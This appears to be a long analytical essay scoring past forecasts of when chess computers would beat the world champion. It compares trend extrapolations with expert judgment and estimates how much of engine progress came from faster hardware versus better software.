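Before the match, the forecasters who extended a trend had published dates from 1992 to 2000 for the champion's defeat. Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in May 1997, inside that range. But the forecasters had projected playing strength, which a short match measures only roughly. If Deep Blue won without being the stronger player, the right date for scoring the forecasts is later than 1997.

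### How much the 1997 match proved

Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one. A score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of just under 60 rating points. Adding that to Kasparov's rating of about 2815 gives the 2875 that Hsu calculated. Even after allowing for the draws, the 95% interval for Deep Blue's rating runs from about 140 points below Kasparov's to about 310 points above it.

Deep Blue's match victory is also only weak evidence that it was stronger than Kasparov. If two equal players draw half their games, each will win 39% of six-game matches, and the remaining 23% will be tied. A machine 50 points weaker than the champion would still win 21% of such matches, and one 100 points weaker would win 10%. A machine 50 points stronger would win 59%, so Deep Blue's victory was less than three times as likely if it was 50 points stronger than Kasparov as if it was 50 points weaker.

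Kasparov had won the 1996 match 4–2. Over both matches Deep Blue scored 5.5 out of 12, which would put it about 30 points below him. Pooling the matches probably understates the strength of the 1997 machine, because the team had roughly doubled its speed and reworked its evaluation function since the first match. IBM retired Deep Blue after the second match, so there were no further games to settle how it compared with Kasparov.

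Regan got more information from the same games by rating the moves instead of the results. He had a much later program, Rybka 3, analyse nearly every legal move in each position to a reported depth of 13 plies. He then used a statistical model to turn a player's departures from the best moves into a rating. The model was fitted to thousands of games by players rated from 1600 to 2700. He left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. The ranges below are two standard errors either way.

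| Match | Deep Blue's score | Deep Blue's rating from its moves | Kasparov's rating from his moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2 out of 6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| 1997 | 3.5 out of 6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |

Deep Blue's lead was 305 points in the first match and 265 in the second. Each lead has an error of more than 300 points, so neither is conclusive alone. Their average is 285, with an error of about 225, which suggests that Deep Blue played more accurately.

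However, Deep Blue had the larger lead in the match it lost. Regan cautions that his method measures accuracy more than the difficulties a player creates for the opponent, and that, strictly speaking, it measures similarity to Rybka 3, which is itself a machine. A human who aims for positions that a computer misjudges may get a poor rating for moves that win. The error ranges are also wide enough that Kasparov may have played a little below his usual level in both matches.

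Two well-placed judges did not think that Deep Blue had overtaken Kasparov. Levy (1997) weighed the arguments after the match in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* and put Deep Blue among the world's top four, alongside Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Vladimir Kramnik, who took the title from Kasparov in 2000, wrote in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's history of these contests, *Man Versus Machine* (2018), that Kasparov was still much the stronger player and had lost his nerve. While preparing for his own match against a computer, Kramnik had gone through the 1997 games with the commercial program Fritz running on a laptop. He found that Fritz chose Deep Blue's move nine times out of ten in positions that called for deep calculation, and usually chose a slightly better move in positional decisions. This evidence is informal, but it fits Regan's figures, which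 put Deep Fritz at 3055 ± 140 in 2002.

### Later dates for the crossing

AI Impacts argues that Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov does not show that it would have had a higher rating than him. It dates the point at which machines overtook the best human player to 2006, when Rybka 1.2's rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list passed Kasparov's peak rating. However, its study of historic trends treats the 1997 match as the point at which chess machines became superhuman.

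The Swedish list has the advantage of thousands of games at tournament time limits, compared with Deep Blue's six. But the programs play one another, so those games don't tie their ratings to the human scale. The date when a program first passed Kasparov's record rating also depends on the hardware. Until 2008 the testers ran every program on a 1,200 MHz processor. When they moved some programs to a newer machine, the average program on the list gained 120 points. Rybka had passed Kasparov's record by only 51 points, so a program could easily have passed it sooner if the testers had changed hardware earlier.

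Matches against people suggest much the same period for programs on ordinary computers. Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew with Deep Junior and with another version of Fritz in 2003. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, the reigning champion, 4–2. Kramnik thought that people and machines stayed close in strength for 10 to 15 years, and that by about 2010 no human had a chance.

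The fastest special-purpose machine first won a match in 1997, while a program on a home computer didn't pass the human record until 2006. The fastest machine's true rating probably passed the champion's sometime between those dates, but nobody could have observed exactly when. Kasparov played Hsu's machines only in 1989, 1996 and 1997, so one of them could have beaten him only in those years, however smoothly the machines improved.

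### The trend forecasts in years

In 1986, Levy plotted the performance ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 against the calendar year and extended the line, which reached world-champion level in 1994. Jay Whitley summarised this trend forecast in a newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993).

The table scores it alongside the other dated forecasts. "Early" means that the forecast date came before the event.

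| Forecast | Published | Date given | Scored against 1997 | Scored against 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, from ratings by year | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early | 12 years early |
| Hsu and colleagues, from speed | 1990 | "perhaps as soon as 1992" | 5 years early | 14 years early |
| Kurzweil, deadline | 1990 | By 2000 | Met, 3 years to spare | Missed by 6 years |
| Kurzweil, later account | After the match | 1998 | 1 year late | 8 years early |

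Only the first three can count as predictions. Levy expected a wait of eight years, but it took 11. Hsu's team expected about two years and needed more than six and a half. Levy's forecast was respectable and the team's was poor, although "perhaps as soon as" marks 1992 as an optimistic date.

All three forecasts fail when scored against 2006. That test is harsh on Hsu's team, who were forecasting their own special machine, not a home computer. The failure matters more for Levy and Kurzweil, because a line through machine ratings is meant to show when machines become the stronger players, and a machine can win a match before then.

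In October 2002, Kurzweil forecast that programs on personal computers would routinely beat all humans at chess within the decade. The forecast did well, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik four years later.

### Whether the inputs were right

A forecaster can get the date right even with wrong inputs, so the inputs need a separate check. From Belle to Deep Blue, the speed of the best machine rose from 160,000 to 200 million positions per second, a factor of 1,250, or 10.3 doublings. At Newborn's rate of 100 rating points per doubling, a machine that started at 2250 should have reached about 3280.

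Estimates of Deep Blue's rating run from about 2700, the low end of Moravec's figure, to about 2900. The actual gain was therefore 450 to 650 points, or roughly 45 to 60 points per doubling. Part of that gain came from better evaluation and search, so speed alone presumably added less. Newborn's rule overestimated the gain by a factor of about two over this range.

Regan's ratings, which are based on the moves played, allow a separate but much less precise check. They put Belle at 2180 ± 300 at the 1983 US Open. Deep Blue in 1997 would then be 670 points stronger, with an error of about 355, and the gain per doubling would be between 30 and 100 points.

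The error in the slope alone should have made a 1983 forecast years too early, but the usual assumption about hardware was wrong in the opposite direction and could have offset it. If Deep Blue's true rating in 1997 was 2800, the best machine had gained 550 points in 14 years, at 53 points per doubling of speed. Its speed had therefore doubled every 16 months, whereas a forecaster might have assumed two years, based on ordinary computers. The next table starts from 2250 in 1983 and corrects the slope and the doubling time separately.

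| Points per doubling | Speed doubles every | Date for 2800 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Newborn's rule) | 2 years | 1994 |
| 53 (actual) | 2 years | 2003–04 |
| 100 (Newborn's rule) | 16 months (actual) | 1990–91 |
| 80 (Belle at greater depth) | 2 years | 1997 |

With both inputs wrong, the forecast misses by three years. Correcting either of them makes it worse, by up to four years. The last row gives exactly the right date because its two errors cancel. The 80-point gain and the two-year doubling time are each about one and a half times the actual figure. A forecaster who published 1997 on this basis would have looked very skilful while being wrong about both how chess strength depends on speed and how fast the machines would become.

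The errors cancelled partly because they were linked. Each doubling of speed added fewer rating points as machines improved, which made it more worthwhile to build special hardware and pay for many processors, and IBM did both. But IBM's spending was not guaranteed to make up for the shrinking gain. Without a sponsor of that size, the corrected slope and the ordinary hardware trend would have given a date of 2003 or 2004.

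Both inputs to the Hsu team's forecast were too high, so their errors did not cancel. The Spectator reported in December 1989 that the team expected to go from a million positions per second to a billion within two years. More than seven years later, Deep Blue reached 200 million at best. The team also assumed that each doubling of speed would add about 80 rating points. Even with Deep Blue's true speed, that assumption would have given a rating of about 3250 on the American scale, or perhaps 3150 on FIDE's.

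The forecasters who assumed that the rating gain per doubling of speed would shrink came much closer on the rating. At 40 points per doubling, Robinson's calculation gives about 2850 for a machine with Deep Blue's actual speed. Stanback's table gave 2763. Both figures fall within the range of later estimates. Their caution was justified, although neither man had strong data for the gain he assumed and Stanback was writing only months before the rematch.

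The moves that the machines played support this too. Regan rated Deep Thought's play in seven events in 1988 and 1989. The average of these ratings, with more weight on the more precise ones, is about 2755, with an error of about 110. Deep Blue's 2850 in 1997 is only 95 points higher, after eight doublings of speed. Allowing for the errors, the gain was at most about 40 points per doubling. Deep Thought's opponents were mostly much weaker than Kasparov, which may have made good moves easier to find, so the true gain could have been somewhat larger, but a gain of 80 points per doubling is still hard to reconcile with these ratings.

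### Predictions by judgment

How useful the trend forecasts were depends on what people would have believed without them. The best-known prediction made without a trend, and the least accurate, came in November 1957, when Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. He and Allen Newell, both pioneers of artificial intelligence, published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The prediction was about 30 years early. Simon later said, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, that he had been off by a factor of four.

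Simon and Newell, who had no rating to extrapolate, based their prediction on the speed of progress in their own field, including a chess program they were writing with Cliff Shaw. A chess expert quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* had read the articles about that program and recalled laughing at the prediction, "because I knew too much about chess".

Levy's bet began with similar optimism. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how Levy, then Scottish champion, beat the computer scientist John McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference in Edinburgh in August 1968. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and Donald Michie, their host, took on half of McCarthy's stake. Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7 (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*). He did eventually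 lose a match to a program, 4–0 to Deep Thought in December 1989, but this was 21 years after McCarthy's prediction rather than ten.

In 1973, Levy himself erred in the other direction by underestimating computers. He speculated that no program would gain the International Master title before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Hitech passed 2400, the rating required for that title, in 1988. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* includes Levy's statement and part of a 1979 interview, by which time he had completely changed his mind. He was now certain that a computer would become a "terrifyingly good" champion, because computers would be perhaps 100,000 or a million times faster within a decade.

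He had started to reason from hardware, but his hardware forecast was far too high. According to Rocks's February 1989 newspaper column, *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, the top programs of the late 1970s examined about 4,000 positions per second and Deep Thought examined 700,000, a 175-fold increase in roughly a decade. Even Deep Blue was only about 50,000 times as fast as those earlier programs.

Levy had begun to waver before the bet ended. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) quotes him as saying he would "need odds the next time". His next dated prediction, in *The intelligent gamer* (Levy, 1984), was that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game within ten years. This proved cautious, as Deep Thought did so in four.

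Strong players tended to underestimate machines. Hsu and colleagues report that Kasparov, asked at a January 1988 press conference whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year. In a 1989 interview translated in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov called the idea of a computer world champion "Ridiculous!" Larsen said in 1993 that it was nonsense to expect a machine to beat Kasparov in 1994, and suggested "maybe in twenty more years".

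Asking many people the same question at the same time is a fairer test of judgment. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Levy and Newborn asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a computer would be able to defeat the world champion. Whitley, who took the results from their 1991 book, gave the mean as 2005, excluding answers of "never", and thought the median was about 2000.

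He then put the question to the newsgroup in March 1993. Seven people gave answers that were either for a match or didn't specify whether they meant one: early 1994, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2020, some time from 2010 to 2020, and never. The median answer was 2008. The person who answered "never" thought no champion would agree to play once machines were clearly improving.

The table lists the predictions about the world champion for which the forecaster showed no calculation.

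| Forecaster | Made | Date given | Scored against 1997 | Scored against 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | By 1967 | 30 years early | 39 years early |
| Hans Berliner | 1989 | By 1992 | 5 years early | 14 years early |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early | 12 years early |
| Larry Kaufman | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early | 11 years early |
| Edmonton survey, median | 1989 | About 2000 | 3 years late | 6 years early |
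| Edmonton survey, mean | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late | 1 year early |
| David Levy | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late | 8 years late |
| Jim Adams | 1990 | By 1994 | 3 years early | 12 years early |
| Newsgroup, middle answer | 1993 | 2008 | 11 years late | 2 years late |
| Robert Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late | 4 to 14 years late |
| Bent Larsen | 1993 | About 2013 | 16 years late | 7 years late |

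Rocks reported that Berliner was confident a successor to Deep Thought would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. A year later, Berliner's own team published a pessimistic paper on deeper search.

In the 1989 survey Hyatt answered 2000, but in 1993 he pushed his date at least ten years later. He had studied how his program, Cray Blitz, handled an isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop but no friendly pawn can defend. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and the program could not search deeply enough to tell which. He concluded that its search was already good enough and that its limited chess knowledge held it back. His observation about the pawn was sound, but it led him to a less accurate forecast than the one he made in 1989. Deep Blue's builders added a lot of chess knowledge, but the machine did not have to evaluate such positions as well as Kasparov did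 to beat him.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Most of the large apparent advantage of Levy's 1986 trend line over Simon and Newell's forecast comes from timing. Simon and Newell made their forecast 40 years before the outcome. They had no series of ratings to extend, because the first full working program was reported only in 1958, according to Tony Marsland's history in the collection introduced by Thompson (1990). Levy had nearly 20 years of ratings and was forecasting only 11 years ahead.

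Trend forecasts were not clearly more accurate than expert judgment when made a similar number of years ahead. The median answer in the Edmonton survey, given eight years before the outcome, was three years too late. Levy's trend line was three years too early at 11 years ahead, and the forecast by Hsu's team was five years too early at less than seven years ahead. If the outcome is dated to 2006 instead, the mean answer in the Edmonton survey is off by one year, closer than every trend forecast.

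The people surveyed also knew about the trend. Many of them built chess programs or followed the ratings closely, so their guesses probably included some mental extrapolation. Richard Title, for example, a participant in the 1993 discussion, reckoned that a new personal computer would be four times as fast, that this was worth less than a ply, and that a program rated 2400 would therefore reach 2600 at most, which was not enough to beat Kasparov. The survey therefore compares an explicit trend line with the opinions of informed people who had already taken much of the same trend into account.

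Levy offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because he used both methods. His extrapolation gave 1994, three years before the match. His personal guess, made three years after the extrapolation, gave 2014, which was 17 years too late. Hyatt's 1993 revision shows the same weakness of judgment, because someone who knows what a program does badly can easily overestimate how much that matters. In a 2005 interview quoted by Müller and Schaeffer, Murray Campbell recalled that people had kept expecting progress to tail off, first around a rating of 2200, then around 2400, then around 2500. Each time the machines passed the level, people redrew the graph. However, Levy is only one person, and Campbell was speaking after the fact.

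The sceptics also had evidence. At the Harvard Cup, an annual contest between computers and American grandmasters, the grandmasters beat a team that included Deep Thought and Hitech by 13.5 to 2.5 in 1989. In the later contests nearly all the machines were microcomputers, which scored 25% in 1991 and 35% in 1995. Each player had 25 minutes for the whole game, which favours machines. These results were good reason to expect ordinary computers to need many more years, and the later guesses fit 2006 better than 1997. But the contests gave little idea of what IBM could do with special chips.

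An extrapolated line is still easier to correct than a guess like "Maybe in twenty more years", which can't be checked until the 20 years have passed. Anyone could have checked Levy's line against new ratings every year, or asked Hsu's team how many positions per second they had reached, and moved the date accordingly.

A larger difficulty is that the surviving trend forecasts are a selected sample, because people remember and repeat the ones that came out well, sometimes making them sound more accurate than they were. AGIRecord, an online tracker of predictions about AI, gives Kurzweil's 1990 forecast as 1998, although his book's section on the chess championship gave a deadline of 2000. According to the same entry, the predictions he published with it, such as speech recognition replacing keyboards, did not come true on schedule. Levy's 1997 review covered two decades of predictions to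 show who had been nearly right and how close they came. He compared the guesses with two extrapolations, one from positions per second and one from the yearly rise in playing strength, and used the results to help judge whether Deep Blue had become stronger than Kasparov.

Failed forecasts from before 1986 would be especially useful for scoring the method. Rocks wrote in 1989 that chess programmers' predictions had so far been "wildly optimistic", and Berliner's team made a similar complaint a year later. Neither said which forecasts they meant. If some of those were extrapolations that gave dates, the method's average error was larger than the three years by which Levy's line missed.

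## Separating the effect of faster hardware from that of better programs

Levy's 1986 trend line, Kurzweil's 45 points a year, and a technology curve drawn through different machines all include the effects of both faster computers and better programs. Attributing such a forecast to hardware may therefore count the programmers' work as an effect of faster computers.

The forecast date depends heavily on how much of the improvement is attributed to faster hardware and how much to better programs. From Belle in 1983 to Deep Blue in 1997, the best machine gained roughly 550 rating points. If half of that came from better programs, faster hardware added about 20 points a year, and a machine that improved only through speed would not have reached Deep Blue's level until 2011.

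### New programs on old computers

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two tests comparing a leading program from an earlier period with one from a later period. The first runs the old program on its own hardware and measures how little computing power the new program needs to beat it. The second runs the new program on its own hardware and measures how much computing power the old program needs to keep up. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment.

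He expected the answers to differ because programmers write for the computers they have. A newer program may be better on any machine, but it is also better suited to a fast one. The test at the old computer's level measures mainly the general improvement, while the test at the new computer's level also includes the benefit of being designed for fast machines.

A contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, hippke (2020), had already tried a version of the old-hardware test in *Measuring hardware overhang*. He simulated 10,000 matches pitting Stockfish 8, rated about 3400 on 2019 hardware, against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He slowed Stockfish by limiting how many positions it could examine. He then used old benchmark results to convert positions into MIPS, and MIPS into the year when ordinary processors reached that speed.

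When slowed to 68 MIPS, Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level, a rating of 2850. A 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. By this estimate, if the program had been available then, a home computer could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him.

In a 2021 revision, hippke used speeds that Stockfish 8 had reached on old processors, which changed the figures but not the overall pattern. On a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, Stockfish 8 examined 6,200 positions per second, or about 1.1 million in three minutes. Deep Blue averaged 126 million per second, about 20,000 times as many. In the Houdini series, a million positions per move corresponds to a rating of about 3000, so it is at least plausible that Stockfish 8 would play near Kasparov's level on the Pentium.

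The date is less certain. hippke did not play the games on a 486, and he allowed an error of up to two years in matching speeds to dates, most of the three-year lead. He also kept the memory constant, though old computers had less of it, but he later judged that this made a difference of only a few points for Stockfish. The link to human ratings matters more. Stockfish's rating of 3400 comes from games between computers. Near a million positions per move, doubling the speed was worth about 70 points to Stockfish 8, so an error of 100 points would move the date by roughly three years. Self-play probably errs in the other direction. If it exaggerates the loss from slowing the program down, Stockfish 8 would have been stronger on the 486 than he calculated.

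The test also has the 486 run a program, Stockfish 8, that a team with only 486s could hardly have developed. Christiano points out that programmers gained some of the knowledge in modern programs by using large computers, for example to play huge numbers of games. Regan notes that programmers now set the weights in evaluation functions by massive testing.

### Matches between unequal machines

Actual games support the claim that software improved a great deal. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) describes a match he arranged after hearing two strong players attribute all recent progress in chess programs to faster computers. He ran the new Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program from 2006, on a fast quad-core PC. To compare the hardware, he timed Komodo searching 20 plies from the starting position on both devices and found that the phone was about 50 times slower.

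Komodo won four games and drew two, and this 5–1 score corresponds to a lead of 280 rating points. Silver stopped at six games because he had to enter the moves by hand, but the lower end of a rough 95% interval that accounts for the draws is still about 100 points in Komodo's favour. The result also fits the rating lists, where Komodo was about 460 points ahead on more equal hardware. A 50-fold handicap is 5.6 doublings, which at 50 points per doubling would have reduced Komodo's lead by 280 points, to 180.

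Readers objected to the prescribed openings and the short match, and some doubted that the phone was so slow. One of them had found his own PC to be 41 times faster than his phone. Another asked whether software from 2006 could make efficient use of a 2014 processor. Silver had measured the speed difference with Komodo, not Shredder, so Shredder's true advantage may have been smaller than 50-fold.

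*The future of computer chess* (2025), a forum thread, includes one contributor's account of a test with a more extreme handicap. Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, played a 2020 version of Stockfish that did not yet use a neural network. Both ran on the same 2020 hardware. Fruit had 1,000 times as long to think, or about ten doublings, but still lost heavily, so the extra time did not make up for 15 years of better software.

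Deep Fritz, which drew with Kramnik in 2002, is a comparison much closer in time to the 1997 match. Regan rated its moves about 200 points above Deep Blue's. The margins of error are too large to show that Deep Fritz was better, but it probably played at least about as accurately as Deep Blue.

Deep Fritz ran on general-purpose processors and examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue. Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* reports that the blogger's dual-core PC examined 4.5 million positions per second on a chess benchmark about ten years after Deep Blue's victory. At that speed, Deep Fritz would have been 28 times slower than Deep Blue, a difference of nearly five doublings. If each doubling was worth 50 points, better software made up for about 240 points in five years.

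That calculation somewhat overstates the software's contribution, because Deep Blue's many processors examined some positions that a single processor would have skipped. But programs soon reached this level on much smaller computers. In 2009, Pocket Fritz scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament while running on a phone, and Regan rated its moves at 2905 ± 165.

### An old program on a new computer

The opposite test is harder because an old program must first run on a modern computer. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke wanted to use the 1997 version of Fritz but found no way to connect it to modern testing software. He instead played Rebel 6, a program from one of the strongest families of the 1980s and 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on equal modern hardware.

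Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish and lost the rest, which implies a rating difference of 941 points, with a stated error of 63. Subtracting that from Stockfish's rating of 3630 gives Rebel 2689 on the modern machine, compared with 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, so the faster computer added 274 points. The total gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern machine was 1,215 points, so hippke credited 23% to hardware and 77% to software.

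The two starting ratings come from different lists. If the lists differ by 100 points, hardware's share could be from 16% to 28%. His estimate of a roughly 200-fold increase in speed is also uncertain, because it is based on 17.5 million positions per move, but the processor speed and time limit he reports imply only about 3 million.

A larger problem is that the share depends on whether one upgrades the computer or the program first. The table shows all four combinations. The figure for Stockfish on the old computer is an estimate from hippke's first study, which put Stockfish 8 at 2850 on the slightly slower 486 and at about 3000 on a computer with half the power of a 200 MHz Pentium.

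| Program | 90 MHz Pentium, 1994 | Computer of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish | about 2900 (version 8) | 3630 (version 13) |

If the computer is upgraded first, it adds 274 points and the new program then adds 941. If the program is upgraded first, it adds about 485 points and the new computer then adds about 730. Hardware's share of the same total improvement is therefore 23% in the first case and 60% in the second. Even if Stockfish would have reached 3000 on the Pentium, hardware's share in the second case would still be 52%. The estimate combines two versions of Stockfish, but it is clear enough that the shares differ because a fast computer helps Stockfish much more than it helps Rebel. Neither calculation lets us attribute that extra benefit to hardware or software alone.

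The two tests agree better over a shorter period, as hippke found when he compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. When he slowed the newer version down instead, he found a factor of 30, though from only ten games. A good desktop processor became about eight times as fast over the same years.

He concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress, because an eightfold speedup closed 189 points of a gap that was 379 points on one rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. But both gaps were measured with the programs on equal hardware, so they contain only the software gain. Adding the 189 points to each gap to get the total progress reduces hardware's share to between 23% and 33%. Measuring both gains in doublings of processor speed avoids having to choose between the two gaps.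 Better software was equivalent to five doublings and faster processors supplied three, so hardware's share was three-eighths.

### Dividing the credit over several decades

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at a much longer period, four decades in which chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year. She estimated how much faster hardware should have contributed and attributed the rest to better software. Her estimates were "very noisy" but consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of the gain.

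Hardware's estimated share of the improvement depends heavily on how many rating points a doubling of speed is worth. Suppose speed doubles every two years. At 50 points per doubling, hardware adds 25 points a year, or half the total gain of 50. At 30 points per doubling its share is 30%, and at 80 points it is 80%. Each of these values is defensible for some program at some level of strength.

Grace's evidence is better at ruling out the extremes. Levy and Newborn argued in their 1991 book that an extra ply was worth 200 points, because between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about that much for each ply that faster hardware added. Grace points out that this credits better software with almost none of the gain over those 11 years. She finds that implausible, since later programs clearly improved even when the hardware stayed the same. For example, Rybka 4.1 was just over 200 points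 stronger than the 2006 version, Rybka 1.1, on equivalent computers.

The Swedish rating list jumped in 2008, when its testers introduced faster computers and a new version of Rybka at about the same time. Two other lists also jumped when that version appeared, although their hardware had not changed. AI Impacts therefore attributes the Swedish jump partly to hardware and partly to software. The yearly ratings alone would not have been enough to separate the two effects.

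Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give hardware far more credit. They collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against people until 2006 and computer championships after that. They then fitted a straight line to 31 observations of rating against the logarithm of positions per second:

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)

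A tenfold increase in speed is associated with a gain of 242 rating points (standard error 16), or 73 points per doubling. They compare this with the Deep Blue team's 1995 planning figure of 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling. Variation in computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings, and they attribute the other 12% to factors such as better algorithms.

The line gives Belle a rating of about 2340, which is reasonable, but it gives Deep Blue nearly 3090 at 200 million positions per second, well above most estimates. Individual programs typically lie about 180 points from the line. Ratings in the data rose by 37.6 points a year, so an error of that size shifts a forecast by nearly five years.

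The 88% also differs from Grace's half because it measures how closely the ratings follow the line, which they could do even if speed caused only part of the progress. Suppose speed doubles every two years and each doubling adds 35 points, while programmers add another 20 points a year by other means. Ratings then rise by 75 points for every doubling. They form a perfect straight line when plotted against the logarithm of speed, so computing power "explains" 100% of the variation, even though it caused only 35 of every 75 points, or 47%.

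This example has nearly the same slope and yearly gain as the real data, so the close fit is consistent both with Grace's estimate and with a much larger share for hardware. To separate the effects, an analyst needs programs from the same period on computers of very different speeds, or programs from different periods on equal computers. The chess record contains few such cases, because the calendar year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in computing power. More efficient code also raises the number of positions searched per second on the same processor, so that number doesn't measure hardware alone.

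Besides the fit, Thompson and colleagues support their claim about causes with engineers' experiments, which show that more computing improves performance, and with the large sums that people paid for faster machines. Both are good evidence that speed helped, but neither shows how much of the total improvement came from speed. In their conclusion, they say that the contribution of computing power implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it. Under that wider definition, the 88% no longer conflicts with Grace's estimate, but it also doesn't separate the effect of hardware from that of software.

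### Why better search makes speed more valuable

Besides adding a fixed number of points, better programs can change how many points a faster computer adds, mainly by lowering the effective branching factor. Regan describes two methods, null-move pruning and late move reductions, that accept some risk of error to lower it further than alpha-beta does.

Null-move pruning works because making a move is nearly always better than passing. The program supposes that one side passes. If that side still stands so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program stops examining it. The method fails in positions where passing would be better than any move. These occur mostly in endgames, where programs can often recognise them in advance.

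With late move reductions, a program ranks the moves using the results of its previous, shallower search. It then searches the first few to full depth and the rest perhaps three or four plies less deeply. The program may therefore not find a strong move that looks poor at first until a later round searches deeply enough, but the effective branching factor can fall below two.

If each extra ply multiplies search time by six, as with alpha-beta alone, a computer 1,000 times as fast searches just under four plies deeper. If the factor is two, it searches ten plies deeper. The rating gain is less than 2.6 times as large, because the program with the lower factor examines many lines less thoroughly at each nominal depth. Even so, it can gain many more points from each doubling of speed. Houdini gained 208 points from the doubling that began at a rating of 2100, while Belle gained about 80 per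 doubling at a broadly similar level. Both figures come from self-play, and the programs differ in many other ways, but Houdini's larger gain is in the expected direction.

Other methods help only on suitable hardware. A bitboard stores the location of each kind of piece as a 64-bit number, with one bit per square. Programmers had discussed the idea since the late 1950s, but according to Regan it gained a decisive advantage only with 64-bit processors, which can handle a whole board in a single operation. Grace estimates that moving to a 64-bit system was worth about 30 points. Programs that use neural networks are an even clearer example. hippke found that one of them, Leela Chess Zero, lost strength faster than Stockfish on slow processors, and that some old machines could not run a large network at all.

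In the 2025 forum discussion, Thorsten Czub says that the way to prove progress in software is to beat the best programs of the 1980s on their own 8-bit computers, with 64 kilobytes of program memory and 8 kilobytes of working memory. He adds that Martin Bryant, who wrote one of those programs, also thinks that hardware and software progress are connected. The test is fair for general improvements. But it excludes any method that needs more memory or a faster processor, so a new program could fail it and still use a modern computer far better than an old program does.

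### Whether hardware was a good guide to software

This connection is one defence of forecasting from hardware. Faster computers made new search methods worthwhile and let programmers test many more changes, so the hardware trend was also a rough guide to software progress. A forecaster using a slope like Newborn's, which includes both effects, would only need to predict that programmers would keep finding ways to use the extra speed, without predicting individual inventions.

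A sceptic can reply that the two trends kept pace by luck. Hitech gained 263 points in five years without faster hardware, and most of the progress on the rating lists from 2006 to 2013 came with one new version of Rybka. Such uneven software progress may average out over decades, but it can easily shift the date of a particular milestone by several years. Deep Blue's team relied on special hardware and a better evaluation function. The machine owed little to a lower branching factor, which was still about 5.6.

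Events after 1997 favour the sceptic. Thompson and colleagues found that spending on chess hardware peaked with the Kasparov matches and then fell, yet programs continued to improve. About 20 years after the 1997 match, Coding Horror estimated that an eight-core PC could examine 28 million positions per second, still less than a quarter of Deep Blue's average. Deep Fritz had beaten Kramnik more than ten years earlier, so a forecast that PCs would beat the champion only when they matched Deep Blue's speed would have been more than ten years late.

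## Deciding whether the method suits another case

Forecasts outside chess often combine the same three elements, which are a measure of performance, a rate of improvement, and a level that someone cares about. The chess record suggests six conditions to check before trusting such a forecast. Chess itself met some of them only partly, so the list is more useful for finding a forecast's weak point than for passing or failing it. Without a shared scale, or a method that gains from computing power, the forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. If other conditions aren't met, the forecaster can still extrapolate, but the date will be off, often by years.

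1. People and machines have scores on one continuous scale. Chess machines could play rated people under the ordinary rules, so programmers could follow their progress from beginner to grandmaster, although games near the top were scarce. The condition fails if the only test is the final event. A record of matches against world champions would have shown nothing but defeats through 1996. It also fails if machines earn their scores only against one another. One sign is that different ways of linking the two scales give dates years apart, as the 1997 match and the Swedish rating list do.

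2. The same program gets stronger on a faster computer. Brute-force chess programs did, because extra speed let them search deeper. This is the cheapest condition to test, since it only takes one program and several speeds. If strength barely changes, or rises only when someone rewrites the program, a hardware trend can't supply a date.

3. Someone has measured the gain per doubling close to the target. Chess did poorly here: forecasters had to extend Newborn's line far beyond his data, and it overestimated the later gains by a factor of about two. A forecaster should worry if the gain is smaller in the upper half of the data than in the lower half, or if the samples are too small to tell. A target close to perfect play is another bad sign.

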